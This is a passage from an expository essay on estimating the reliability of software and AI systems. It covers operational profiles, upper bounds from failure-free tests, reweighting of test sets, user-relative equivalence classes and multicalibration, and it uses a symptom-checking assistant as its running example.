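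They then asked which kind of testing leaves the program more reliable once programmers have fixed every failure it finds. In their mathematical models, each kind did better in some cases. To see how debug testing can do better, suppose that one input in 10,000 fails in ordinary use, and that all the failures involve dates at the end of February. A thousand operational tests have less than a 10% chance of including a failing input. If a tester suspects those dates, and one in ten of the inputs she tries with them fails, 20 tests give her an 88% chance of finding the fault. But if her suspicions are usually wrong, she will spend her time on faults that rarely cause failures, like those in Adams's 5,000-year class.

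Even when debug testing improves a program more, it doesn't estimate how reliable the program has become, because the tester chose cases for their difficulty. Zhao thinks many benchmarks for language models have the same limitation. Their designers select hard tasks to expose weaknesses or to separate one model from another, so a model's failure rate on those tasks may be far from its failure rate for any group of users.

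### From test results to an upper bound

To estimate a failure rate by operational testing, engineers go through four steps:

1. They draw *n* cases at random from the operational profile.
2. They run the system on each case, starting from the same state every time, and use an oracle to judge whether it failed.
3. They divide the number of failures by *n* to get an estimate.
4. They calculate an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results.

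The fourth step matters most when the system hasn't failed at all. An estimate of zero would be absurdly optimistic after ten tests and more plausible after ten thousand. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

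$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Engineers who repair the fault generally need fresh tests to return to 3/*n*, because they ran the earlier ones on a different program.

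A run of 1,000 successes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at 95% confidence it doesn't rule out a failure rate of just under 0.3%. A system with that rate has only slightly more than a 5% chance of handling the next 1,000 cases without failing.

The rule also assumes that each test provides separate information. Ten replies from one conversation don't, because a misunderstanding in the first reply can spoil the other nine. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If the replies come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is ρ, then *n* replies are worth only

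$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 2,000 replies in conversations of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 364. If none of the replies failed, the upper bound would be roughly 0.8% rather than 0.15%. Testers can avoid part of this problem by counting whole conversations as single cases, but conversations may also resemble one another, for example when several customers write in about the same power cut.

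### Failures that are rare and grave

By the 3/*n* rule, testers need 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that testing can prove that a program has no faults only if it covers every input. They add that judging future reliability from a finite series of tests is especially difficult for systems that must almost never fail.

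Testers can do better when they know which rare cases to worry about. Suppose one message in 100,000 to the symptom assistant describes a child with meningitis. A sample of 1,000 messages drawn from the profile has about a 1% chance of including at least one such message. But the makers could collect 300 descriptions of meningitis. If the assistant recognises all of them, its failure rate on such descriptions is at most about 1%, and it will miss meningitis in no more than about one message in ten million.

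This combines the two kinds of testing, since the makers choose difficult cases and then multiply the result by how often those cases occur. But it works only if the 300 descriptions resemble what frightened parents type, and it doesn't protect against dangers nobody thought of. Zhao accepts that engineers may need other evidence, such as an analysis of the system's design, safeguards that contain a failure, and monitoring during use. He also treats safety and security as separate from reliability. A system with a low average failure rate can still be unsafe if its few failures kill people, and an attacker will choose inputs that fail instead of drawing them from a profile.

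### Reweighting an existing test set

Makers who have tested their system on the wrong mix of cases can sometimes reweight the results instead of testing again. Each result's weight is the share of that kind of case in real use divided by its share in the test set. The symptom assistant's makers, for example, could reweight the results from 1,000 test cases to match the layperson's mix.

| Kind of case | Test cases | Share in test set | Share in layperson's use | Weight | Cases × weight |
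|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook case | 800 | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 100 |
| Complete patient description | 150 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 300 |
| Description omitting a key symptom | 50 | 5% | 60% | 12 | 600 |

With the earlier success rates, the weighted average is (100 × 95 + 300 × 85 + 600 × 50)/1,000, or 65%. The makers have reached the layperson's figure without running any new tests.

They pay for it in precision. The 50 incomplete descriptions now account for 60% of the result, so one more failure among them lowers the estimate by 1.2 points, while one more failure on a textbook case lowers it by about a hundredth of a point. Statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size:

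$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800(0.125)^2 + 150(2)^2 + 50(12)^2} = 128$$

The reweighted score of 65% is about as precise as a score from 128 cases drawn directly from the layperson's use. Its 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, compared with less than 2 points for the original score of 91.25%. If the makers had known the profile beforehand and drawn all 1,000 cases from it, the margin would have been about 3 points.

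Weighting can't make up for a kind of case that the makers never tested. Suppose 20% of laypeople's messages include a photograph of a rash, and the test set contains no photographs. The weight for these messages would be 20% divided by zero. If the assistant succeeds on 65% of the other messages, its overall reliability could be anywhere from 52%, if it fails on every photograph, to 72%, if it succeeds on every one. To narrow that range, the makers have to test the assistant on some photographs, however many textbook cases they have already tested.

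The makers may not know the exact weights. If they know only that between 50% and 70% of laypeople's messages omit a key symptom, and that 10% are textbook cases, the reliability is between 61.5% and 68.5%. That range may be enough, for example if they have already decided that anything below 80% is unacceptable.

If people later use the system differently, its makers can calculate new weights without repeating the tests, as long as its success rate on each kind of case has stayed the same. To notice the change, they need current information about use, and records of what people type are an obvious source.

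### Weighting cells of an image classifier

Musa could list the operations of a telephone product, but an image classifier has only one operation and an enormous number of possible inputs. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimated how often users' inputs would fall in it and how often the classifier would mislabel an input from it. They multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added up the products.

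Their main example was a classifier that assigns one of two labels to points on a square, which they divided into a 250 × 250 grid of cells. They made each cell narrower than the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, so that one label should be correct for the whole cell. When they counted all cells equally, the classifier's failure rate was 0.30%. When they weighted the cells by the profile, it rose to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between the two labels, where inputs were also most common.

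The ordinary test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted figure. On a second set of points, where data were sparse, the ordinary test error was 8.0% and the weighted figure was 0.83%. The researchers interpreted the low weighted figures as a sign that small changes to an input rarely altered the classifier's answer. But they assumed that their data were a random sample from the profile. If so, the ordinary test error was an unbiased estimate of the same failure rate, and the two figures should have been close.

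Their treatment of empty cells may explain some of the gap. Where a cell contained no data, they assumed that the label the classifier gave most often was correct. A cell in which the classifier was consistently wrong would therefore count as almost perfect. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that people might have to label such cells by hand.

The method is also hard to apply to real images. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dividing even a ten-by-ten picture in the same way would produce about 10<sup>240</sup> cells. For photographs and handwritten digits, the researchers compressed the images to a few dimensions and checked only the most common cells. The estimated failure rate for small colour photographs was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. The researchers gave no margin of error for these estimates.

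In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the method and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. They began with the hazards of the whole vehicle, worked out how reliable its classifier would have to be, and used the estimated failure rate as one part of a larger safety argument. They knew of only two earlier studies that had used operational profiles to test machine learning systems, and described such testing as being at an early stage.

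### Estimates for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in a method they call HIP-LLM, for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability. The hierarchy consists of domains, such as coding, divided into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises and data-science problems. They estimate a success rate for each subdomain, then combine these into a rate for each domain, weighting each subdomain by how often users need it. They combine the domain rates into an overall rate in the same way.

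Test results in one subdomain also influence the estimates for others in the same domain. This helps when some subdomains have few tests, but it can mislead because it assumes that a model that is good at one sort of coding is probably good at another. GPT-4o's reading scores of 90.9% and 55.2%, for example, come from the same domain. If the lower score had come from only a few tests, the method would have pulled that estimate up towards the higher one.

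The probability is imprecise because the method starts from a range of opinions about the model. Suppose the symptom assistant succeeds on 25 of 50 incomplete descriptions. A sceptic, whose prior opinion is equivalent to ten earlier cases with two successes, would estimate its success rate as 27/60, or 45%. An optimist, whose prior opinion is equivalent to ten cases with eight successes, would estimate 33/60, or 55%. A tester using the method would report the range from 45% to 55%. With 500 successes in 1,000 cases, their estimates would differ by less than one percentage point, so prior opinions matter mainly when data are scarce.

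The usage profile can affect the reliability estimate at any sample size. The shift towards high-school questions described earlier also lowers GPT-4o's chance of answering all ten of a set of independent questions correctly, from about 26% to 0.5%.

Another reason to doubt the 55.2% is that the researchers' description of their estimates for the high-school questions contradicts their table of scores. GPT-4o is above GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in the description but far below both in the table, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

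The researchers also ran simulations with a known true reliability of 58.6%. With small samples, most estimates fell between 57% and 58%. The estimates were more accurate when the assumed profile exactly matched the true one than when it was based on dataset sizes or differed from the true profile by up to 20%. These simulations test the calculation, but not whether anyone could find the right profile for a real chatbot.

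HIP-LLM applies to tasks that each begin in a new session, with no memory of earlier tasks. The researchers exclude agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools, and long conversations with shared context, because an early mistake in either can affect everything that follows.

### Zhao's ten considerations

Xingyu Zhao, an author of all three of these machine learning papers, argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the existing concept of reliability applies to language models, but that reliability is much harder to estimate for them than for earlier systems. The paper compares five estimation problems, from tossing a coin to running a language model service, under ten headings. For example, anyone can see how a coin has landed, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable.

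Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that answers questions about billing disputes. It can read policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, and it can recommend passing a dispute to a person, but it can't change the account.

| Consideration | What the assessor has to settle | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which failure rate is low enough, and for whom | Serious failures in less than 2.5% of conversations, with 95% confidence |
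| Unit | What counts as one trial | One conversation about a billing dispute |
| Failure and severity | Which outcomes count, and how bad they are | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Oracle | Who or what judges the outcome | Fixed rules or another model, with experts checking some cases |
| Failure process | Whether to model pass or fail, grades of harm, or a rate over time | Each conversation either has a serious failure or doesn't |
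| Dependence | Whether outcomes are linked | Conversations may share a customer, an incident or a retrieved document |
| Operational profile | What users ask for, and how often | The mix of billing problems, languages and customer circumstances |
| Local robustness | How results vary when users put the same request differently | Changes in wording, formatting and attachments |
| Uncertainty | How far the evidence could mislead | An upper bound that allows for errors by the judge as well as chance |
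| Version and lifetime | When the result expires | A new model, prompt, scoring rule or group of users may require a new assessment |

The paper's main addition to Musa's method comes under the heading of local robustness. Zhao distinguishes a demand, which is what a user wants done, from the input that expresses it. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", so its testers need to try only one version. But a language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, and experiments have found that rewording a prompt can make a large difference.

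Let *K<sub>u</sub>(x | d)* be the share of group *u*'s requests for demand *d* that take the form of input *x*. If *P<sub>u</sub>(d)* is how often the group has that demand, and *s(x)* is the system's success rate on the input, then the group's reliability is

$$R_u = \sum_d P_u(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\, s(x)$$

The inner sum is the success rate on one demand, and it can differ between groups that have the same demands. Suppose the symptom assistant succeeds on 90% of messages that give a child's temperature in degrees and on 60% of messages that say only that the child feels hot. If nurses give the temperature nine times in ten and laypeople give it twice in ten, the assistant succeeds 87% of the time for nurses and 66% of the time for laypeople.

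Finding *K<sub>u</sub>* is difficult. Testers can easily generate paraphrases, but they have to show that the paraphrases ask for the same thing and that real users write them about as often as the test assumes. A computer may judge two messages similar even though they need different answers. If the profile already separates messages that include a temperature from those that don't, testers must also avoid counting that variation twice.

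### The billing decision

Zhao supposes that an assessor has estimated the rate of serious failures at 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit of 2.5%, but the upper bound is above it, so the company should not accept the system on this evidence. The true failure rate may still be below 2.5%, but the assessor hasn't shown this with the required confidence.

These numbers are invented, and Zhao gives no sample size. If the conversations were independent and the judge made no errors, 12 serious failures in 667 conversations would give almost exactly these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the assessor would need about 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. If no conversation contained a serious failure, about 120 would be enough by the 3/*n* rule.

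If the judge is biased, a larger sample of conversations would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure. Suppose the company uses a second language model as the judge, and it overlooks a third of the serious failures. The true failure rate would then be 2.7% rather than the measured 1.8%, which puts it over the limit. Zhao therefore wants experts to check a sample of the judgements, and warns that agreement between several judges can't reveal an error they all share.

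Zhao's paper is a research agenda, and nobody has validated the framework as a whole. The published findings it cites concern separate parts of the problem, such as changes in wording or differences between versions of a service. To test the whole framework, researchers would have to start with one group of users, estimate their profile, their wordings and the judge's errors, and predict how often the system will fail them. They would then have to count the failures in later use and check whether the predicted bounds were right as often as they should be.

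## The case for grouping inputs by what the user can tell apart

Engineers combine an operational profile with a system's success rates to estimate how often it will fail a group of people over all their requests. The layperson with a sick child wants to know how far to trust the one answer on her screen. Buijsman would count messages similar to hers, but she can't tell which ones those are, because she doesn't realise she left out the fever. She could instead count every case that looks the same to her as this one.

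A user-relative equivalence class is a group of cases that a user would treat alike, because she cannot tell them apart or has no reason to. No author seems to use that phrase, so it is best taken as a name for a family of views. The closest wording is in *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System* (2023), which sorts attacks on a water-treatment system into classes that "can be defined according to the user's needs". The user there is a tester who wants to avoid running nearly identical attacks.

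### From "looks the same" to a class

Knowing which cases a user can't tell apart is not enough to divide them into classes. A parent with her hand on a child's forehead can't tell 38.0°C from 38.1°C, or 38.1°C from 38.2°C, but she can tell 38°C from 40°C. If every pair she couldn't tell apart belonged to the same class, 38°C and 40°C would also share a class, because steps of 0.1°C connect them.

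We can avoid this by grouping cases according to what she notices. Let *g<sub>u</sub>(x)* be everything that user *u* notices about case *x* and is prepared to act on, including the system's output. The class of the actual case *x*<sub>0</sub> is then

$$C = \{\, x : g_u(x) = g_u(x_0) \,\}$$

A parent who notes only whether the child feels normal, warm or burning hot has three classes. If *P<sub>u</sub>(x)* is how often she meets case *x*, and *s(x)* is the system's success rate on it, the reliability over the class is

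$$R_u(C) = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} P_u(x)\, s(x)}{\sum_{x \in C} P_u(x)}$$

The weights come from her operational profile, so her classes divide up that profile. Inputs in the same class can be very different from each other. Buijsman's computer user can't see the picture, so everything the classifier labels "dog" belongs to one class for that user, even if some of it is static.

A user's reasons for separating two cases depend on what she knows about the system. She can easily tell Monday's answers from Tuesday's, but she has no reason to treat them differently unless she learns that the makers changed the model on Monday night.

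### The average she can act on

The main argument for grouping inputs this way is that a user can rely only on the system's average reliability over the cases she can't tell apart. Suppose a helpline nurse reads the messages that laypeople send to the symptom assistant, along with its answers. She notices when a description leaves out a key symptom that the sender didn't realize was missing.

| Who is judging | What she can tell | Share of messages | Success rate |
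|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Nothing that separates the messages | 100% | 65% |
| Nurse | No key symptom is missing | 40% | 87.5% |
| Nurse | A key symptom is missing | 60% | 50% |

The nurse's two rates average to the layperson's rate, 0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 50% = 65%, because the messages and answers are the same for both. The 87.5% figure wouldn't help the layperson, since she doesn't know whether her message is complete. Any rule she uses for trusting the assistant will treat complete and incomplete messages alike. If she trusts it every time, she will be right 65% of the time.

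The value of the nurse's extra knowledge depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that acting on a correct answer is worth 1 point, acting on a wrong one costs *L* points, and calling a doctor instead is worth 0. With a success rate of *p*, acting is worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Success rate needed | Layperson's average gain | Nurse's average gain |
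|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 33% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 1.5 points | 60% | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 4 points | 80% | 0 | 0.15 |

The nurse never does worse than the layperson, because she can always ignore what she has noticed. She does better only when the success rate needed to act on an answer is between 50% and 87.5%. When mistakes do little harm, she acts on every answer and has no reason to separate the messages, so they form a single class for her too.

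Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell, for 65p, a ticket that pays £1 if the assistant's answer is right. The layperson breaks even on average whether she buys or sells. The nurse makes an average of 18p a message by buying tickets on complete messages and selling them on the others. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* uses this idea to argue that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens, is always relative to a set of tests. A forecast passes if a sceptic with limited information can't exploit it. By that standard, 65% is a good forecast for the layperson but not for the nurse.

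### Different failures and different stakes

A user's failure criterion also affects which answers she has reason to tell apart. A parent deciding whether to go to hospital can treat two answers that name different harmless viruses as the same, but an epidemiologist tracking infections can't, because an answer that names the wrong virus is a failure for her. Zhao adds that the people who judge a system's outputs in a test may not be the people who will use it. PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on language models, shows that such judgements vary between individuals and cultures.

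The stakes differ as well. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the more harm an error could do, the more often a process must succeed before we call it reliable. They borrow a well-known pair of examples about a driver who sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. We are inclined to say that he knows the bank will be open if a late deposit would cost him a small fine, but we want him to check the opening hours first if it would be disastrous.

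Philosophers call this effect pragmatic encroachment, and some reject it. They can say the driver knows just as much in both cases but would be reckless to act on that knowledge in the second. The layperson doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view she needs a higher success rate before she acts on an answer that could harm her child.

High stakes give a user reason to draw distinctions between cases, as the nurse does when mistakes become more serious. But they don't by themselves show that cases should be grouped by what the user can tell apart, since a cautious person could instead demand a score of 99% on the designer's test set.

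Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, has argued that some errors are so bad that their frequency hardly matters. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates this with facial recognition software that identifies suspects. On Humphreys's view, a single egregious misidentification could be reason to stop calling the software reliable, even if its success rate barely changes. Durán rejects that conclusion. He traces such errors to faulty or missing evidence of reliability and looks for conditions that would prevent them.

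But Humphreys gave no rule for deciding which errors are that serious, and Durán assumes that the relevant community will recognise them. Which errors count may therefore vary with the user. An expert who also has DNA evidence can tolerate an occasional misidentification, but a court with no other evidence could convict an innocent person because of one.

### How the user reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt's main target is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. It applies Goldman's theory to computers whose workings nobody can fully check. A person's belief in a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced it. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

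- methods for checking that the program works correctly and matches the world
- analysis of whether its results hold up when conditions change
- its record of success and failure
- expert knowledge

Schmidt and Blatt object that a computer's output becomes a belief only when somebody interprets it, and people interpret it differently. Their example comes from KIARA, a German project to build a robot that explores dangerous places for the emergency services. The robot's display labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while somebody who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt infer that the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

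Caution alone doesn't make the engineer's beliefs more reliable than the novice's. Suppose the robot displays "door, 100%" 100 times and is right 90 times. If both people believe it every time, 90% of each person's beliefs are true, however much the engineer worries. But if the engineer knows that glass panels cause the robot to make mistakes, she might suspend judgement on 15 objects with glass in them, 8 of which are not doors. She then accepts 85 labels, of which 83 are correct, or about 98%. She does better because she can sort the outputs, as the nurse could.

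The objection also applies when the same words lead people to believe different things. Suppose the symptom assistant tells 100 parents that their child's rash is "consistent with measles". Measles is a real possibility for 95 of the children, but only 20 have it. A doctor who reads the phrase as "measles can't be ruled out" would be right in 95 of these cases, while a parent who reads it as "my child has measles" would be right in only 20. Sorting the cases into finer groups wouldn't help a parent who misreads the phrase in all of them.

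KIARA's designers made its radiation map to detect radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead a police officer in a laboratory where something has leaked. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, which the map wouldn't show. An officer who knows these limits can treat a contaminated laboratory differently from a room with a single solid source, but an officer who doesn't will see only a radiation reading in both places.

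Schmidt and Blatt still accept that a computer has its own reliability, which engineers can measure in the usual ways, and that the reliability of the person's beliefs largely depends on it. They give no measurements of how differently people read the same display.

### Equivalence classes in software testing

The equivalence classes in Musa's tests grouped inputs by how the program handled them, not by what a user noticed. *WebMAC* (2026), which presents a system for testing websites, describes the usual method, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into such classes and tries one from each to avoid redundant tests.

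Testing one input from a class is enough only if all the inputs in that class succeed or fail together. Different ways of spacing a sum on Zhao's calculator form such a class. If half the inputs in a class fail, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the problem.

Testers can find classes like the calculator's by studying the program. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing*, a 2026 paper on car software, derives them from old programs that lack documentation. Experts who reviewed these classes thought they largely matched how the software should behave, with minor gaps at the boundaries between classes.

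Classes based on what the user can tell apart are not tied to how the program works. As Zhao points out, inputs that mean the same thing to a person can still carry different risks of failure. Testers therefore have to sample several inputs from each class instead of picking one.

With the nurse's classes, taking one test from each can even be worse than ignoring the classes. A test fails 12.5% of the time on a complete message and 50% of the time on an incomplete one, so the chance that at least one of the two tests reveals a failure is

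$$1 - 0.875 \times 0.5 = 56.25\%$$

Two messages drawn at random would reveal a failure 1 − 0.65² = 57.75% of the time, because incomplete messages are more common than complete ones. If every incomplete message failed and every complete one succeeded, testing one message from each class would always reveal a failure, while two random messages would reveal one 84% of the time.

The nurse's classes are still useful for estimating reliability. If testers draw 400 complete messages and 600 incomplete ones, the 95% margin of error on the overall figure is about 2.7 points, compared with about 3.0 for 1,000 messages drawn without regard to class. Sampling by class therefore takes roughly 15% fewer tests to reach the same precision, and it also gives testers a separate figure for each class.

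### When the classes run out of cases

Each new distinction a user draws can double the number of classes, so ten yes-or-no questions about a message can produce 1,024 classes. Estimating the success rate for one class to within 5 points can take about 385 cases, so testing every class could take nearly 400,000. Reichenbach's rule has the same difficulty.

Classes based on what the user can tell apart stop dividing when she has nothing more to notice, or when further distinctions wouldn't change what she does. Reichenbach's rule had no such stopping point. The layperson has one class, and a nurse with ten questions in mind may treat most of the answers alike. But an expert who notices many differences and has reason to care about them will still have too little data. Zhao suggests supplementing the data on small groups of users with information from larger groups, which helps only if the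 groups are alike.

A method from research on fairness in machine learning goes further. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which adjusts a predictor until it is right on average for each of many groups at once. Suppose the predictor *f* gives every message a probability that the assistant will answer it correctly. It is consistent with a group *S*, to within ε, if

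$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X \in S] - \Pr(\text{success} \mid X \in S) \,\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

The groups can overlap, so the same predictor can serve a nurse who sorts messages by missing symptoms and a paramedic who sorts them by the child's age. The method repeatedly finds a group on which the predictor is wrong by more than ε and shifts the predictions for that group. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The data required grow with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles that part of the requirement.

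Overlapping groups can be more informative together than separately. In an example by the philosopher Renée Bolinger, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only person in both groups. The chance that he didn't pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group. But if he didn't pay, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who did would be 11 different people, and only 10 people paid, so Alfred must have paid. Such complete counts are rare, but the example shows that considering all the reference classes together can sometimes settle a conflict between them.

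Two predictors that pass the same checks may still disagree about many messages. We can collect the messages for which one predictor gives a much higher chance of success than the other, and check how often the assistant succeeds on them. If the first predictor averages 90% on these messages, the second averages 60%, and the assistant succeeds on 70%, both are wrong and we can correct them. Repeating this makes the predictors agree on nearly all messages. Bringing two fairly good predictors to within 5 points of each other on 95% of messages takes something like 34,000 cases, leaving aside constant factors.

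This answers much of the worry about data, but rare groups still require a lot of it. If one message in 1,000 belongs to a group, collecting 385 examples takes about 385,000 messages. Somebody also has to think of the groups. A predictor that gives every message 65% is perfectly consistent with the layperson's single class, and nobody would notice its defects without checking it against the nurse's classes. Even a predictor that passes that check is right only on average for each group and can be wrong about a particular child.

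Large neural networks may also ease the shortage, because they can often predict new cases well even when trained on data with more features than cases, where older statistical methods would have fitted the noise. The makers could train one on the full text of messages to predict when the assistant will fail. But the network's success rate would also be an average over some set of messages, which the makers would have to choose.

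### Does ignorance set the standard?

Suppose a user needs a success rate of at least 60% before acting on an answer. If a message omits the fever, the layperson, whose figure is 65%, may act on the answer, but the nurse, whose figure is 50%, should not. It seems odd that knowing less can entitle someone to believe more. A similar difficulty arises in *Reliabilism and Defeat* with people who ignore excellent evidence.

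A defender of this grouping can accept both verdicts, because each concerns what that person should do with the information she has. The layperson still does worse because she knows less. At that threshold she gains an average of 0.125 points a message, while the nurse gains 0.275. But this defence is too generous to people who could easily have learned more.

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Durán recounts that its guidance system reused Ariane 4 software that tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small for the number. The system had worked properly for Ariane 4 and in earlier tests for Ariane 5. Its record was excellent if you treated the two rockets' flights alike, but the engineers hadn't adequately checked whether it suited Ariane 5's different flight path.

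The classes would be better defined by what a user could tell apart with reasonable care. Someone then has to decide how much care is reasonable, so the standard no longer depends only on the user. It is reasonable to expect rocket engineers to compare flight paths, but not to expect a parent typing at midnight to know which symptoms a doctor would ask about.

The makers of a system can also give users more information about their inputs. If the symptom assistant told the layperson that she hadn't mentioned a temperature, she could make one of the nurse's distinctions herself. If it asked for the temperature, she might complete her description.

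Schmidt and Blatt rely on certifiers, independent bodies that would examine both the system and the training of its users. Developers would give them a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems expected in use and the steps taken to reduce them. This would spare ordinary users a task they can't do alone. But Schmidt and Blatt say little about how certifiers should choose their test cases, beyond referring to typical contexts.

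### Scores that nobody can compare

If each user groups inputs differently, a developer can't publish one figure that lets buyers compare two systems. A hospital choosing between two assistants could end up with one assistant's score for nurses and the other's score for parents. Zhao warns that reliability estimates may measure different things unless independent assessors can agree on what they are measuring.

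The hospital can solve this by comparing both assistants for one type of user at a time. It can test them on the nurse's classes, with the nurse's weights and failure criterion, then do the same for parents. Developers could help by publishing success rates for narrow kinds of case, which each buyer could combine for herself. This works as long as the kinds are narrow enough to separate cases that differ in any way that matters to a buyer. No list of kinds will be detailed enough for every user of a general chatbot, so an ordinary benchmark remains useful for a rough comparison.

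### Choosing a flattering class

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the symptom assistant is 87.5% reliable "for users who describe their symptoms fully", but the figure doesn't help people who can't tell whether they have done so. Users can also mislead themselves by assuming that their own questions are the easy ones.

Chance alone will make some classes look better than they are. If a vendor divides 1,000 test cases into 20 classes of 50, and the assistant's true success rate is 65% in each, the best-looking class will typically score about 78%. The remedy is to choose the classes before seeing the results, as Conee and Feldman's comparison with horse racing suggests. A vendor should also report every class's score and share of use, so that a buyer can check that the scores average to 65%.

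The vendor should have to show that users can do the sorting as well. Suppose the nurse misjudges one message in five, whether or not it is complete. Of every 100 messages, she will consider 44 complete, and 12 of those will lack a key symptom. The assistant's success rate on the messages she considers complete is then

$$\frac{32 \times 87.5\% + 12 \times 50\%}{44} \approx 77\%$$

She can only group messages by whether she thinks they are complete. If she needs a success rate of 80%, the advertised 87.5% would lead her to act on answers she should have passed to a doctor.

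### Believing an answer and choosing a service

A user deciding whether to believe a particular output needs the success rate for the class that output belongs to, but to estimate how often the service will fail her, she needs an average over everything she will use it for. The layperson has only one class, so both figures are 65%. For the nurse, the success rate for a particular output is 87.5% or 50%, depending on the message, and judging any one output by the overall 65% would mislead her.

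A person and an AI system show complementarity when they do better together than either would alone. Researchers measure this over past cases whose correct answers they know. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that a decision-maker can't tell from the result whether to rely on the output in front of her, and that a good average can hide failures for particular groups. They would use the result as one piece of evidence about how reliable the combined process is. That evidence could help a patient or a manager decide whether to accept what a clinician and her software produce together.

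The average over all use also depends on how the user handles each class. Suppose the nurse sorts perfectly, needs an 80% success rate, and receives 1,000 messages. She acts on the assistant's answers to the 400 complete ones, of which 350 are right and 50 are wrong, and passes the other 600 to a doctor. The assistant gives 350 wrong answers in all, but she acts on only 50 of them. A manager worried about harm to patients would put the service's failure rate at 5%. A manager who bought it to save doctors' time might count the 600 referrals as failures too, and get 65%.

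## Experiments that replace or reword the test cases

A layperson with a sick child might type "she's burning up" or "she has a high fever" to a symptom assistant. She has no reason to expect a better answer to one message than to the other, so for her they belong to the same class, but the assistant may handle them differently. Researchers can check this by giving one system two versions of the same task and comparing the results. Since the system stays the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the cases.

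### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that developers have long used to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each label. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photographs than on the original test set. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only about one point of that drop.

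The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. In percentages, a classifier's new score was close to

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. This counts against the obvious explanation, which is that developers had tuned their classifiers to the old test by using it for almost a decade. If they had, the later classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues accept that tuning could still have inflated every old score by about the same amount.

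They suspected the choice of photographs instead. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points when the new set matched the selection frequencies of the original test, and by 3.2 points when every photograph had a frequency of at least 70%. Scores rose by 2.1 points when the set used the photographs that workers had picked most often. The selection rule therefore moved the average score by about 14 points, and the original scores of nearly all the neural networks in the study were within a range of that size.

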